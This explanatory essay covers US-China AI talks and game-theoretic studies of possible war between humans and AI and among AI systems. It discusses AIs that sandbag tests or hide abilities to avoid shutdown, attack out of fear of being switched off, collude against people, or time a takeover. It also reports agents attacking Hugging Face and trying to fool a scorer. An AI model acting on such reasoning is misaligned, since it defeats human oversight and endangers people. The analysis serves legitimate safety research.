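On 16 November the US Commerce Department did impose new restrictions on China, limiting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The restrictions might slow Chinese AI a little, but they do nothing to make American AI safer. By 20 November Trump had told reporters that the two countries could develop safeguards together, but he had also repeated his September line that whoever wins in AI wins, according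 to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

The two presidents had agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The channel resembles the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and it likewise required little sacrifice, because neither country had to give up any AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

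It is uncertain how much the agents' attacks contributed to this agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) noted that it came after weeks of calls for stricter regulation. But the two governments were also trying to improve relations in general. At the same summit, they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

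The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That sounds broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

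But VOA pointed out that no written statement from the talks included it. According to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account said that AI should stay under human control but didn't mention specific limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

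The Iran war, which was fought with AI, had by then given governments months to think about such rules. The agreement may have been partly a response to that war, but requiring a human decision would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, which a person apparently approved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions people must make. He expects deadly mistakes to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

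### The exchange due by November

Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng had led the first AI dialogue in September, as part of trade talks in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The two governments said the next exchange would take place by the end of November.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and that either country should be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement specified who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Without those details, the channel could fail when needed. If AI agents from one country broke into a power company in the other, for example, officials would have to know whom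 to call and whether the incident was serious enough to report.

The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the exchange would take place on 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as scheduled for that month and suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. There seem to be no public reports from the following days that the meeting happened. It may have taken place quietly or been postponed.

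The military talks are better documented. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and a working group on safety at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

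It is too early to call the AI channel a failure. Washington and Moscow took about ten months after the Cuban missile crisis to get their hotline working, and by early December 2026 only about five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face.

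## War between humans and AI systems

Officials who set up an alert channel for AI incidents presumably expect that people will be able to shut down a dangerous system once someone raises the alarm. If the system were strong enough to resist, people would have to fight it or reach an agreement with it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein argues that the two sides would be fairly likely to fight, even if both behaved rationally. A catastrophe of this kind would be a loss-of-control catastrophe, because a war catastrophe has people on both sides.

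### Goldstein's premises

Goldstein's argument covers only AGI of roughly human ability. He assumes its aims would conflict with people's, because nobody knows how to align AI reliably and because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more power and resources, which people also want. He also assumes that AGI could predict people's actions and plan around them.

The AI systems would also have to act together. Goldstein imagines them first going on strike at companies that employ them, then pooling money for research, and eventually running police forces and collecting taxes. But he doesn't think they would need a government, since they could fight a guerrilla war inside a weak state. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared out work and recruited one another without a government, which makes this kind of cooperation easier to believe than it was in 2025.

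War is still not inevitable, because Fearon's bargaining model applies here too. If war destroys 20% of what the two sides are fighting over and each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from fighting and would do better with an equal split. But AIs and people might fail to agree on such a deal, or fail to keep it, for reasons Fearon gives in the rest of his argument.

### Misjudging the odds

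Goldstein gives three main reasons for disagreement about who would win. AI abilities are hard to measure, because a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely an AI is to win a war, and because there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. AI systems are also hard to interpret, because their strategies emerge from training and even their developers can't fully explain them. Finally, AIs and people may analyse the same evidence differently.

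The first two sources might only make both sides unsure, and Goldstein accepts that two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. His argument therefore depends heavily on the third source, which may be weaker than he suggests, because AI systems that learned from human writing might reason about war much as people do.

His point about human overconfidence is more persuasive. People who think AI can never be more than a tool may not seriously consider that they could lose. If they are certain of winning, they expect 80% from war in the example above. The AIs still expect 40%, which brings the total to 120%, so no deal can give both sides what they expect from war.

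### Deals that would not last

Goldstein also expects AI systems to gain power quickly. Developers keep adding data and computing power, which has improved models fairly predictably, and models sometimes acquire a new ability suddenly. AI could also help build better AI, so each improvement would speed up the next. People would then have a reason to attack before they became the weaker side, and AIs that expected this would have a reason to attack first.

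Sudden gains in power are the most dangerous, because two rational sides may be able to keep adjusting their bargain if power shifts gradually. It is unclear how sudden the gains would be. Steady progress can look like a jump on a test that gives no credit for nearly right answers. Winning a war also takes many abilities, which are unlikely to appear all at once.

Some deals would shift power, as when a state gives up high ground such as the Golan Heights. If AIs accepted an off-switch in return for a promise, people could break the promise and use the switch. If people let AIs improve themselves in return for a promise, the AIs could later break it. Allowing only a little self-improvement would reduce the shift in power but wouldn't eliminate it.

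### Fighting without limits

Enemies often limit a war without discussing the limits. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this with focal points, obvious stopping places that both sides recognise, such as a river, a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. China and the United States fought each other in Korea in the 1950s but left each other's territory alone.

Goldstein thinks AIs and people would share few focal points for limiting a war. An army that spares enemy cities hopes to save its own, but AIs might have no cities. They might have no civilians either, if any AI system could join the fighting. A biological weapon that killed millions of people would not harm software, so AIs would not fear retaliation in kind.

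He illustrates the problem with a simple game. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should limit the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Goldstein may be too pessimistic about this, because AIs depend on data centres and power stations in fixed locations. He mentions an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard that would use this. People could publish a "price list" that matched each city to a cluster of computers, which they would destroy if the AIs attacked that city. But some data centres are inside cities, and an AI with copies elsewhere might not lose much.

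### Four remedies and how they could backfire

Goldstein's first remedy is to measure AI abilities better, so that people and AIs are less likely to disagree about who would win. But if accurate tests showed that AIs were about to overtake people, people would have a reason to attack at once. An AI that knew this might deliberately do badly on the tests. OpenAI's agents have already tried to fool a scorer, though their aim was to pass.

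The second is to cap improvements in AI. This directly addresses the commitment problem and would keep AIs at a level where people could probably defeat them. But AIs might fight to remove the cap. It could also fail suddenly if a country broke it after stockpiling chips, causing the kind of jump Goldstein fears. A cap still seems the most useful of the four because it would reduce the danger even if AIs never kept a bargain.

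The third is to make AIs more like people. They could analyse evidence as people do, have separate civilian and military systems, and perhaps have bodies. Goldstein suggests giving them a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war could stay within its borders. But a territory would also give them somewhere to build weapons out of human reach, and an AI that resembled people more closely might fear death more. He separately proposes building AIs that think very differently from one another, so that they would find it harder to unite against people, but it would be hard to do this while also making them all think like humans.

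His fourth remedy is to let AIs take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. He points to research showing that democracies rarely fight each other. But AIs can copy themselves, so they could soon outnumber human voters and legally take permanent power, which would be a loss-of-control catastrophe even if it prevented a war.

### Replacing attack with trade

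Goldstein also wants to give people and AIs more reason to trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops this idea into a proposal for legal reform.

They start from today's law, which treats an AI as its owner's property. A company would happily replace an AI that shared 40% of its goals with one that shared 80%, and the police and courts would back the company if the first AI resisted. An AI that understood this would expect people to shut it down or retrain it. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

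| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Threatening to punish the AIs wouldn't help, because they already expect to lose everything.

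A law against deleting AIs would not reliably keep the peace either. In the model, such a law forces people to leave a peaceful AI something when they exploit it. Suppose people then get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI gets more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if attacking a peaceful opponent had been worth only 3,999, no division could give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. People might also repeal the law later, and the AI would know that.

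Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because after a war there might be no court left to enforce it. But AIs and people could make many small trades, such as a new vaccine for some computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 they could get from a successful attack. Peace is then the best outcome for both, but mutual attack remains an equilibrium because neither side wants to be the only peaceful one.

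The figure of 1,667 is too optimistic. An AI that had already made 2,000 trades might keep the proceeds after an attack, so it should compare the 5,000 it would gain by attacking with the value of future trades. If each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, future trades are worth only 3,000 on average, less than the gain from attacking. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which reduces the value of later trades, and say that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But with heavy enough discounting, no number of trades would be enough. However, a trade might be worth far more than 3, and an attack might be worth less than 5,000 if AIs and people already depended on each other.

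People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost work. An AI short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself.

An AI short of energy would be more dangerous, because people need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein admit that such an AI would have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark", though they add that a very powerful AI might solve the shortage by inventing fusion reactors.

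They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but neither shows what happens when one side could soon do without the other.

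The proposal could backfire if AIs spent their earnings on weapons, political influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make the rights conditional on AIs not increasing their ability to harm people. They also oppose giving AIs rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their abilities private. These conditions are sensible but work only while people can enforce them.

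### Attacking out of fear

Most writers on the dangers of AGI worry that it would carry out a task in a way nobody foresaw and cause a disaster as a side effect. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) argues that they have neglected the possibility that AGI might see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. If so, efforts to keep AGI under control could bring about the catastrophe they are meant to prevent.

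Suppose an AI cares only about surviving and has a 60% chance of winning if it attacks now. If it waits, there is a 30% chance that people will shut it down. It waits, because a 70% chance of surviving is better than a 60% chance. If people then adopt stricter controls that raise the chance of a shutdown to 50%, it attacks.

But if the stricter controls also keep the AI away from weapons and cut its chance of winning to 20%, it would wait, even with a 50% chance of a shutdown. Totschnig's warning therefore applies most to controls that threaten an AI without weakening it. It is not a good reason to leave AI uncontrolled, since an AI that faces no threat could still cause a disaster as a side effect.

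### When one side is far stronger

Some critics of Goldstein say that a misaligned superintelligence would be more like a hurricane than a rival state, because nobody could negotiate with it. Unlike a hurricane, a superintelligence could understand an offer, but it might have no reason to accept one. Goldstein largely concedes this. He leaves out AIs much stronger than people because, he says, models of conflict have no application to "humans who step on ant-hills".

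Suppose, in the bargaining model, that an AI has a 99% chance of winning and a war would destroy only 1% of the world's resources. The AI can expect to get about 98% of the resources from a war, so it won't settle for less. The bargaining range, which was 20% wide when the sides were equal, is now 1% wide, and people can keep at most about 2%. If the AI is certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, the range disappears.

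Two per cent of the world economy might still be enough for people to live well. If the AI made the economy a hundred times larger, people would have about twice as much as they do today, but they would have no way to stop the AI from taking this share too.

The critics and Goldstein mostly disagree about how long AI would remain at roughly human strength. Goldstein thinks that level covers a wide range of abilities, but his own argument about self-improvement implies that AI could pass through the range quickly. If AI went from clearly weaker than people to overwhelmingly stronger in a month, there would be little time for a war or a treaty.

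### Whether a misaligned AI would avoid people

Other critics think a misaligned AI would be more likely to cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them than to attack them. They point out that species with different aims rarely try to exterminate each other. People benefit from bees, avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. A more capable AI could kill people more easily, but it could also trade with them more easily or get what it wanted elsewhere. So greater ability doesn't by itself make extermination more likely.

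The comparison with jellyfish is a good reply to anyone who thinks conflicting aims must lead to war. But jellyfish can't decide to switch people off, whereas people could decide to switch off an AI. People have often wiped out animals or germs that threatened them when it was practical, as with wolves in Britain and smallpox everywhere. An AI that ignored people could also be deadly, just as farmers who clear a rainforest kill animals they usually have nothing against.

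An attack on humans could be likely even if most misaligned AIs would leave people alone. If developers built twenty powerful misaligned AIs, and each had an independent 5% chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be 64%.

### Where "war" is the right word

A war between humans and AI requires both sides to use organised force. Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems into those that people can reliably control, those that could reliably overpower humanity, and a broad group in between. War is possible mainly with the middle group, because shutting down the first kind would be closer to police work or engineering, and an attack by the second would be a conquest or an extermination.

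A conflict can be a war even if one side is much weaker. Finland was far weaker than the Soviet Union when they went to war in 1939. It lost about a tenth of its territory but kept its independence, partly because it inflicted such heavy losses on the invaders. A reasonable test is whether the weaker side can do enough damage to change what the stronger side does. People with only a 10% chance of winning could meet that test if they could destroy much of the hardware an AI needed, but not if the AI could kill them before they organised any resistance.

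The best time for people to act would be before a war was possible, when they could stop a dangerous AI just by switching it off. But an AI that expected this would have a reason to hide its abilities until it could resist, so people might not know when to act.

A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a loss-of-control catastrophe even if people won. A much smaller war would also be one if it left AIs permanently in charge. A war that killed a few thousand people and ended with the AIs shut down would not be one, and it might persuade governments to control AI before a stronger system appeared.

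A war would also be some evidence that people could still resist. An AI that could take power quietly would have little reason to fight openly, so a war would suggest that the AI was too weak for a quiet takeover, had misjudged its strength, or was responding to a human attack. A war would still be only weakly reassuring, since the AI could win. Peace wouldn't be very reassuring either, because an AI that had already gained control through manipulation might have no need to fight.

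## War among AI systems

Even if people were too weak to fight a superintelligence, another superintelligence might be able to. Some people therefore hope that AI systems with different aims would fight or restrain one another, leaving humanity safer than a single powerful AI would. For this to work, the systems would have to turn on each other instead of joining forces against people, and people would have to survive the fighting.

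Survival is far from certain, because a war among AI systems could itself be a loss-of-control catastrophe. If such a war killed hundreds of millions of people, AI systems would have killed them in pursuit of their own aims, even if none of those aims was to hurt people.

### Why AI systems might fight each other

Suppose one AI aims to fill the universe with paperclips and another aims to fill it with pencils. Each would be an obstacle to the other's goal, just as people might be. The same conflict could arise between two versions of one company's system, because an update can change what a system aims for. If the old version aims for blue paperclips and the new one for red, the new version would threaten the old one's goal as much as a competitor's product would.

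Real systems would probably be less single-minded. An AI that could get most of what it wants from a modest amount of computing power would have little reason to fight for more. Even the paperclip and pencil AIs might do better by dividing the universe than by fighting over it. Fearon's model implies this for any two parties that lose something by fighting.

A war also requires at least two powerful AIs at the same time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask in a draft paper whether the first AGI would eliminate its rivals before they could protect themselves. In their simplest model, the first AGI succeeds if it can prepare an attack before the second has arrived and prepared a defence. If the second AGI arrives 15 days after the first and needs three days to prepare, it is safe 18 days after the first arrives, so an attack that takes 30 days to prepare comes too late. If the second AGI arrives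 after 60 days and an attack takes only six days to prepare, the first can attack before the second is able to defend itself.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that a successful first attack is fairly likely. Research on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, because a defender has to find the same weakness the attacker found. A defender with enough resources to fix most of its weaknesses may do better. But if Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are right, the first AGI might conquer its rivals so quickly that there would be no war among AI systems to protect anyone.

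### Whether to attack now or wait

If several AIs did survive, each would have to decide when to act. One blogger has modelled this choice for AIs that want everything for themselves. In this model, an AI has to defeat humanity and then the other AIs. Its chance of success is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the "effective" number of AIs in contention, which includes itself and counts weak AIs for less than strong ones.

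An AI that waits grows stronger, but it also faces more rivals. Suppose an AI starts alone, with a 1% chance of defeating humanity. In the first case below, each year that chance doubles and the number of contenders grows by half. In the second, the chance grows by half each year and the number of contenders doubles.

| Year of attack | Final success if the AI outgrows its rivals | Final success if the rivals outgrow the AI |
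|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.1% |

In the first case, the AI should wait about six and a half years, until it is certain to defeat humanity. By then there are about fifteen contenders, so its chance of final success is about 7%, and waiting longer only adds rivals. The AI might also prefer a quicker but riskier plan. If such a plan gave it a 50% chance of defeating humanity after three years, when there would be between three and four contenders, its chance of final success would be about 15%.

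In the second case, the AI should attack immediately, whether its initial chance of defeating humanity is 10% or 0.001%, because every delay makes final success less likely. The weakest AIs would therefore be the least willing to wait, and people would see many failed attacks.

These growth rates are invented, and the model leaves out some reasons for an AI to wait. It treats a failed attack as no worse than never attacking. But an AI that people were happy to keep running might get something it valued without a fight. If that were worth 5% as much to it as total victory, it would not risk losing it for a 1% chance of winning. The number of contenders might also grow slowly if building AGI took an enormous data centre. AIs would then have less reason to attack early, but people would have fewer systems to watch.

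### Failed attacks as warnings

A series of failed attacks could warn people before any AI was strong enough to win. But the attacks would themselves be dangerous. If a hundred AIs each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%.

The danger would be much smaller if people learned from each failed attack. Suppose the first attacker had a 1% chance of success, and people improved their defences enough after each attack to halve the next attacker's chance. The chance that any attack succeeded would then stay below 2%, however many AIs attacked. But governments and companies would have to act on the warnings quickly, and their response to the AI break-ins of 2026 was mixed.

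They would also have to recognise that an AI had attacked. Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it disclosed the break-in to its servers in July 2026. People could easily mistake an AI's failed attack for a software fault or the work of human hackers.

Failed attacks would also reveal more about weak AIs than about strong ones. The AI in the first case gives no warning for more than six years, then attacks when it is certain to defeat humanity. Even after many failed attacks, there could be several stronger AIs with good reasons to wait, and a world without failed attacks could be just as dangerous.

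An AI might even benefit from a warning to humanity. In the second case, the number of contenders doubles every year. Suppose another AI's limited attack in the third year frightens people into restricting new systems, so that the number then grows by only 20% a year. Even if the upheaval also halves the first AI's chance of defeating humanity, its best chance of final success rises to about 2%, twice what it would get from attacking at the start. If the restrictions come only in the sixth year, there are already too many rivals, and the AI would have done better to attack at the start.

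Restrictions that apply only to new AIs could therefore protect a dangerous system that is already in use and looks safe. After an attack, governments would need to re-examine existing systems too.

### When rivals combine against the leader

In the model so far, an AI defeats humanity first and fights its rivals afterwards. But a weapon that could defeat humanity might also destroy every other AI. The other AIs would then have an urgent reason to help people stop the leading AI. After that, a new leader would emerge, and the rest would unite against it.

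People could benefit from this rivalry. If they tried to shut down one AI, the others might welcome the shutdown and would resist only measures that hurt all of them, such as turning off the electricity grid.

This kind of protection would have to work repeatedly. If people and their temporary allies had a 90% chance of stopping each leader, they would have only a 59% chance of stopping five in a row. The leader could also win over some of its rivals by offering them a share of its gains. The second- to tenth-strongest states could probably overpower the strongest if they joined forces, but they rarely try, because they disagree with each other and some would rather side with the leader.

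Some of the AIs that opposed the leader might also be bad allies. An AI that wanted to maximise human happiness would try to stop the paperclip AI from killing everyone, but it might keep people alive only to fill them with morphine.

### Whether rivals could trust each other

Two AIs that both want to defeat humanity could help each other by waiting until they are strong enough. Each would also have to worry that the other might attack it first. The blogger illustrates this with the following payoffs:

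| | B attacks first | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks first** | 20 each | A 51, B 10 |
| **A waits** | A 10, B 51 | 50 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. By attacking, A gets 51 instead of 50 if B waits, and 20 instead of 10 if B attacks. The same is true for B, so both attack and end up with 20 each.

But an AI gains only one point by betraying a partner that waits. If attacking takes two points off the attacker's score, because it uses up resources or alerts people, a successful betrayal yields 49 points and waiting yields 50. Neither AI would then gain by breaking an alliance first. Mutual attack is also stable, since an AI under attack would get 18 points by fighting back and 10 by waiting.

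A's choice would still depend heavily on how much it trusts B. If attacking takes two points off A's payoff, A should wait only if it thinks B is at least 89% likely to wait. If attacking takes off five points, that threshold falls to 56%, and if it takes off more than ten, A should wait whatever B does. A larger first-strike advantage would make betrayal more tempting. If a successful surprise attack were worth 80 points, losing two or five would make little difference. The table shows only that alliances between AIs might fail.

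The blogger gives other reasons to doubt that an alliance would last. People can ask a court to enforce a contract, but the only party able to punish a powerful AI for breaking an agreement might be another AI that wanted both partners gone. An AI that was falling behind would also have a reason to strike before its partner became much stronger. And an AI that wanted people's trust could gain it by exposing the others.

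### The case for an alliance against people

Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that people could not rely on divisions between AI systems. Powerful rivals often exploit weaker parties together, even when they hate each other. Ruthenis's explanation is that the powerful can bargain with each other faster and more often than with the weak, so any deal they reach is likely to serve their own interests.

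Suppose two industrial countries both want to colonise a small tribe's land. A member of the tribe offers to lead one country's soldiers into a position where they can defeat the other's. The offer is attractive at first, but the two countries meet each other many times before the next meeting with the tribe. One hints at the offer to gain an advantage in another negotiation. The other guesses what the offer was and makes a better one. The two countries agree to divide the land without consulting the tribe.

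People could be in a similar position with advanced AIs. A person might offer an AI some extra computing power for exposing a rival AI, while the rival offered it a share of the world. The AIs might also predict each other more easily, because good reasoners who face the same problem should often reach the same answer. People would struggle to predict the AIs or to check whether they meant to keep their promises.

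AIs might go further than an alliance and combine into one system. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and act without knowing everything about each other. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers and employees to serve the whole company. Two AIs might avoid the last problem too by creating a third AI to pursue a combination of their aims.

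If a war would do so much damage that two equally strong AIs could each expect only 40% of the prize, merging into one AI that gave equal weight to both sets of aims could give each of them 50%. Merging would also solve Fearon's commitment problem, because once the original AIs had shut down, neither could break the deal.

Dai later drew two conclusions from this in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The first is a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who has compared humanity's future to retirement in a country run by much more capable robots. Hanson hopes the robots would have a reason to respect human property if the same laws also kept peace among the robots. Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need laws for that purpose, so the laws that protected people could disappear.

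He also concludes that safety measures might put an AI at a disadvantage. An AI that let people shut it down or change its aims might be unable to merge with one that didn't. If merged AIs were much stronger, the safer AI could lose to them, so a safety method would have to preserve an AI's ability to cooperate with others.

Merging may be difficult. Each AI would have to check that the new system had the agreed aims and that the other AI had not secretly kept something back. They would also have to agree on how much weight to give each set of aims, and could fight over that. AIs in 2026 can't merge in this sense. If the ability develops gradually, people may see partial versions of it first, though rapid improvement in AI could leave them little time to respond.

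### What colonial history suggests

Colonial history offers evidence on both sides. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European rivals agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, with no African rulers present. To reach this agreement, the Europeans only had to prefer dividing Africa to fighting over it, even if they disliked and distrusted each other.

But the colonial powers also fought each other often, and local peoples fought on both sides. Commenters replying to Ruthenis argue that competition was far more common than cooperation, and that a people's choice of ally could greatly affect its fate. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence partly because Britain and France both preferred a buffer between their colonies, though it still had to give up a lot of territory to each.

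Siam was useful to both empires as an independent country. People would need to be similarly useful to rival AIs, or the AIs would at least need to lose little by leaving people alone. An AI that could do all its own work might not need human help or a human buffer between it and its rivals.

### AIs that take humanity's side

Another reply to Ruthenis is that some AIs would probably be at least partly aligned with people and could form a coalition around what they have in common. The others might form a rival coalition, but they would have little in common beyond opposing the first. One commenter compares the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

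The comparison with the Second World War is less reassuring than it looks. The Soviet Union did much of the fighting on the Allied side, although its government shared few aims with those of Britain and the United States. Two AIs with opposed goals could also cooperate just long enough to defeat humanity, much as Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland between them in 1939 despite being bitter ideological enemies. The two countries were at war with each other less than two years later, but Poland still lost about a sixth of its people during the war.

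Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to explain why several AIs might be safer than one. Suppose each AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, people have a 90% chance of living under a misaligned superintelligence. If there are very many, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Even that minority could protect people by joining a larger coalition, as small states sometimes do in international politics.

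With only ten AGIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%, assuming that their chances are independent. They might not be, because if every developer used the same flawed training method, all ten could be misaligned.

An aligned minority would also need a settlement that gave it some lasting power. If the ten AGIs were equally strong and fought until only one was left, the chance that the winner was aligned would still be 10%, the same as with a single AGI, and people would have gone through a war as well. The advantage of having several AIs therefore depends on their not fighting until only one is left.

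Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that misaligned AIs would work together by default. He argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that collusion generally becomes harder as the number of systems grows and as their knowledge and roles become more varied. He thinks developers have practical reasons to build many varied systems, such as using one to find mistakes in another's work.

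A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a plot fails if any member refuses to join, and each member independently has a 90% chance of joining. The chance that every member joins would be 81% for two AIs, 12% for twenty and less than 1% for fifty. But copies of one AI would tend to make the same choice, so fifty copies might be almost as reliable as one. A plot might also succeed without every member.

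Some critics reply that twenty systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain. That is a fair warning against relying on their rivalry, but the systems might still fail to agree. Drexler and Ruthenis could both be right, because Drexler describes systems with limited jobs and Ruthenis describes independent agents with long-term aims. A company that wanted AIs to check each other would have good reason to use different models in different roles, but it still would not know how they would behave once they no longer needed people.

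### How capable AIs could still go to war

AIs might be able to solve both of the problems Fearon identified by proving how strong they are and making promises they cannot break. A bargaining model published in June 2026 suggests they could still end up at war.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs, Alice and Bob, that dispute a resource. In the first phase, each can commit itself to a procedure for bargaining. It can also choose to find out what the other has committed to, or to spend longer preparing. This phase ends when each knows the other's procedure. In the second phase, the procedures determine what each side demands and what it will do if the demands clash.

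Alice's procedure might be to demand everything if she can prove that Bob would give in, and otherwise to insist on at least 50% and fight if they disagree. If Bob has committed to getting at least 70%, their demands add up to 120%, and by the time they both know this, it is too late to change them.

A numerical example shows why each AI might make such a commitment despite the risk of a fight. Suppose the resource is worth 100, and each AI can demand either 60 or 40. If one demands 60 and the other 40, both get what they ask for. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 and get 50 each. If both demand 60, they fight, and each gets 30 on average.

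An AI that thinks its rival is 70% likely to demand 40 expects 51 from demanding 60 and 47 from demanding 40. If both AIs think this, both demand 60 and go to war, even though each is right about the cost of war and its chance of winning, and wrong only about what the other would demand.

Alice could avoid the war by looking at Bob's demand before making her own. But if Bob knew that she would look first and give way, he would demand 60. The same problem arises if she promises to lower her demand whenever their demands clash. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* gives a similar example, in which two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% before either can see that the other has done the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between AIs, published both the agenda and DiGiovanni's model.

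More intelligence would not necessarily help AIs avoid conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that even extremely capable AIs might start with different assumptions about each other, and that there may be no single rational demand for them to agree on. Being able to read each other's code could help them find a settlement, but it could also make threats more believable and so more attractive to make. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, also from the Center, gives incompatible commitments as a central example of how AIs could fail to find a peaceful solution.

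DiGiovanni deliberately leaves reputation, hidden information, and the choices of human developers out of the model. Only two AIs bargain at a time, but an AI that expected to deal with many others might avoid war to seem trustworthy, or fight to seem tough. Developers might also train AIs to be more cooperative. The model shows how a war between capable AIs could happen, but doesn't estimate how often one would.

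The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes that AIs could make such conflicts less destructive through "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how they bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. In one example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share and the other 80%, and if they can't agree, the second will set off a doomsday device. They could agree in advance to keep their original demands but, if these clash, to try to take over without using the device.

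This would spare anyone the device would have killed, but people would still face two AIs trying to take over. The AIs would design the agreement to benefit themselves, so it might protect their data centres but not human cities. The centre thinks advanced AIs will probably adopt such agreements on their own, but worries that an early mistake could make the agreements impossible.

### What AI agents have done so far

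The best-known example of large-scale cooperation among AI agents is the attack on Hugging Face, but those agents were not rivals. Most of them were working on similar tests, and an agent usually gave up little by helping another.

In wargames run by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues, AI models on opposing sides escalated against each other. The rivals in Rivera and colleagues' games were copies of the same model. Similar AIs may therefore cooperate in one setting and fight in another, depending on the goals people give them.

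The games are weak evidence about how AIs with their own conflicting aims would behave, because the models were playing national leaders and may have been imitating leaders in books and films. The Hugging Face agents' behaviour was real, but they had little to fight over.

A better experiment would give models from different developers conflicting tasks and a limited supply of computing power they all needed. The models could fight over it, divide it or appeal to a person with some ability to help them. Researchers could see whether the models treated the person as an ally or made a deal without her. Researchers could also vary the number of models and the gain from betrayal, to see whether larger and more varied groups find it harder to cooperate.

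Such a test could show how current models behave and which kinds of training make them more likely to fight, but not how a superintelligence would behave, since a small prize in a test is very different from control of the world. Today's models may also be unusually bad negotiators. The Center on Long-Term Risk has found, informally, that they mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements even when someone explains the idea at length. More capable models might avoid some wars that these models would get into through bad negotiating.

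### People as bystanders

AIs that fought each other would have good reason to attack power stations, communications and chip factories, which people also depend on. Hospitals, water pumps and food distribution all need electricity, so an attack on a data centre's power supply could kill many bystanders.

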